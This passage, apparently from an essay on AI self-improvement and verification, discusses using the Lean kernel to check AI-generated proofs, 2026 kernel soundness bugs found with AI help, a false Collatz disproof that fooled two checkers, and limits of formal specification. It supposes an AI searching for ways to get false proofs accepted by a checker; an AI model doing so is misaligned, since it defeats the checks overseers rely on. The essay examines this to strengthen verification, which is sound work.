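*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) says that the certificate moves trust from the model to the Lean kernel. The kernel can check a proof without any information about how an AI found it, so the same kernel can check proofs from systems far more capable than the people who wrote it. If every generation of AI submits its proofs to the same kernel, no generation has to prove its own soundness. This is a much better reason than Löb induction to think that the obstacle is mild in practice.

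The kernel does have to be correct, and in July 2026 it was not. On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs. On 28 July, Lean fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even under this procedure. This second bug involved nested inductive types, and the largest gap in Carneiro's verification of Lean's theory concerns inductive types.

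The second bug was discovered through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. The independent checker nanoda did not share the bug, but older versions of it had a different one, and the false proof exploited both. In an account quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Leonardo de Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since fooling two of them took two separate bugs, but that users need up-to-date versions of both checkers.

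Harrison considered a related worry about his own work, that a bug in HOL Light might have let him "prove" HOL Light correct. He thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in that one proof, and he could also have a different prover recheck it. Both answers are reasonable if errors are accidental, but they are weaker against an AI that searches for a way to get a false proof accepted. The Collatz case shows that a false proof can be made to pass two checkers.

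Even a perfect kernel can check only what someone has stated formally. In the slides for his 2006 talk, Harrison judged problems in specification and modelling more likely than false proofs caused by prover bugs. noze makes a similar point about OpenAI's results, where a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. We can specify correct behaviour for a compression library, but nobody knows how to do this for "the successor will not harm anyone". For now, a kernel can check only fragments of that claim, and people have to judge the rest from tests and other evidence.

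Outside checking also leaves open who approves changes to the checker. When Lean's developers replaced the faulty kernel in July, people decided that the new version was better. Nobody used the old kernel to check a proof of this, and its bug could have been exploited to make it accept such a proof for any replacement.
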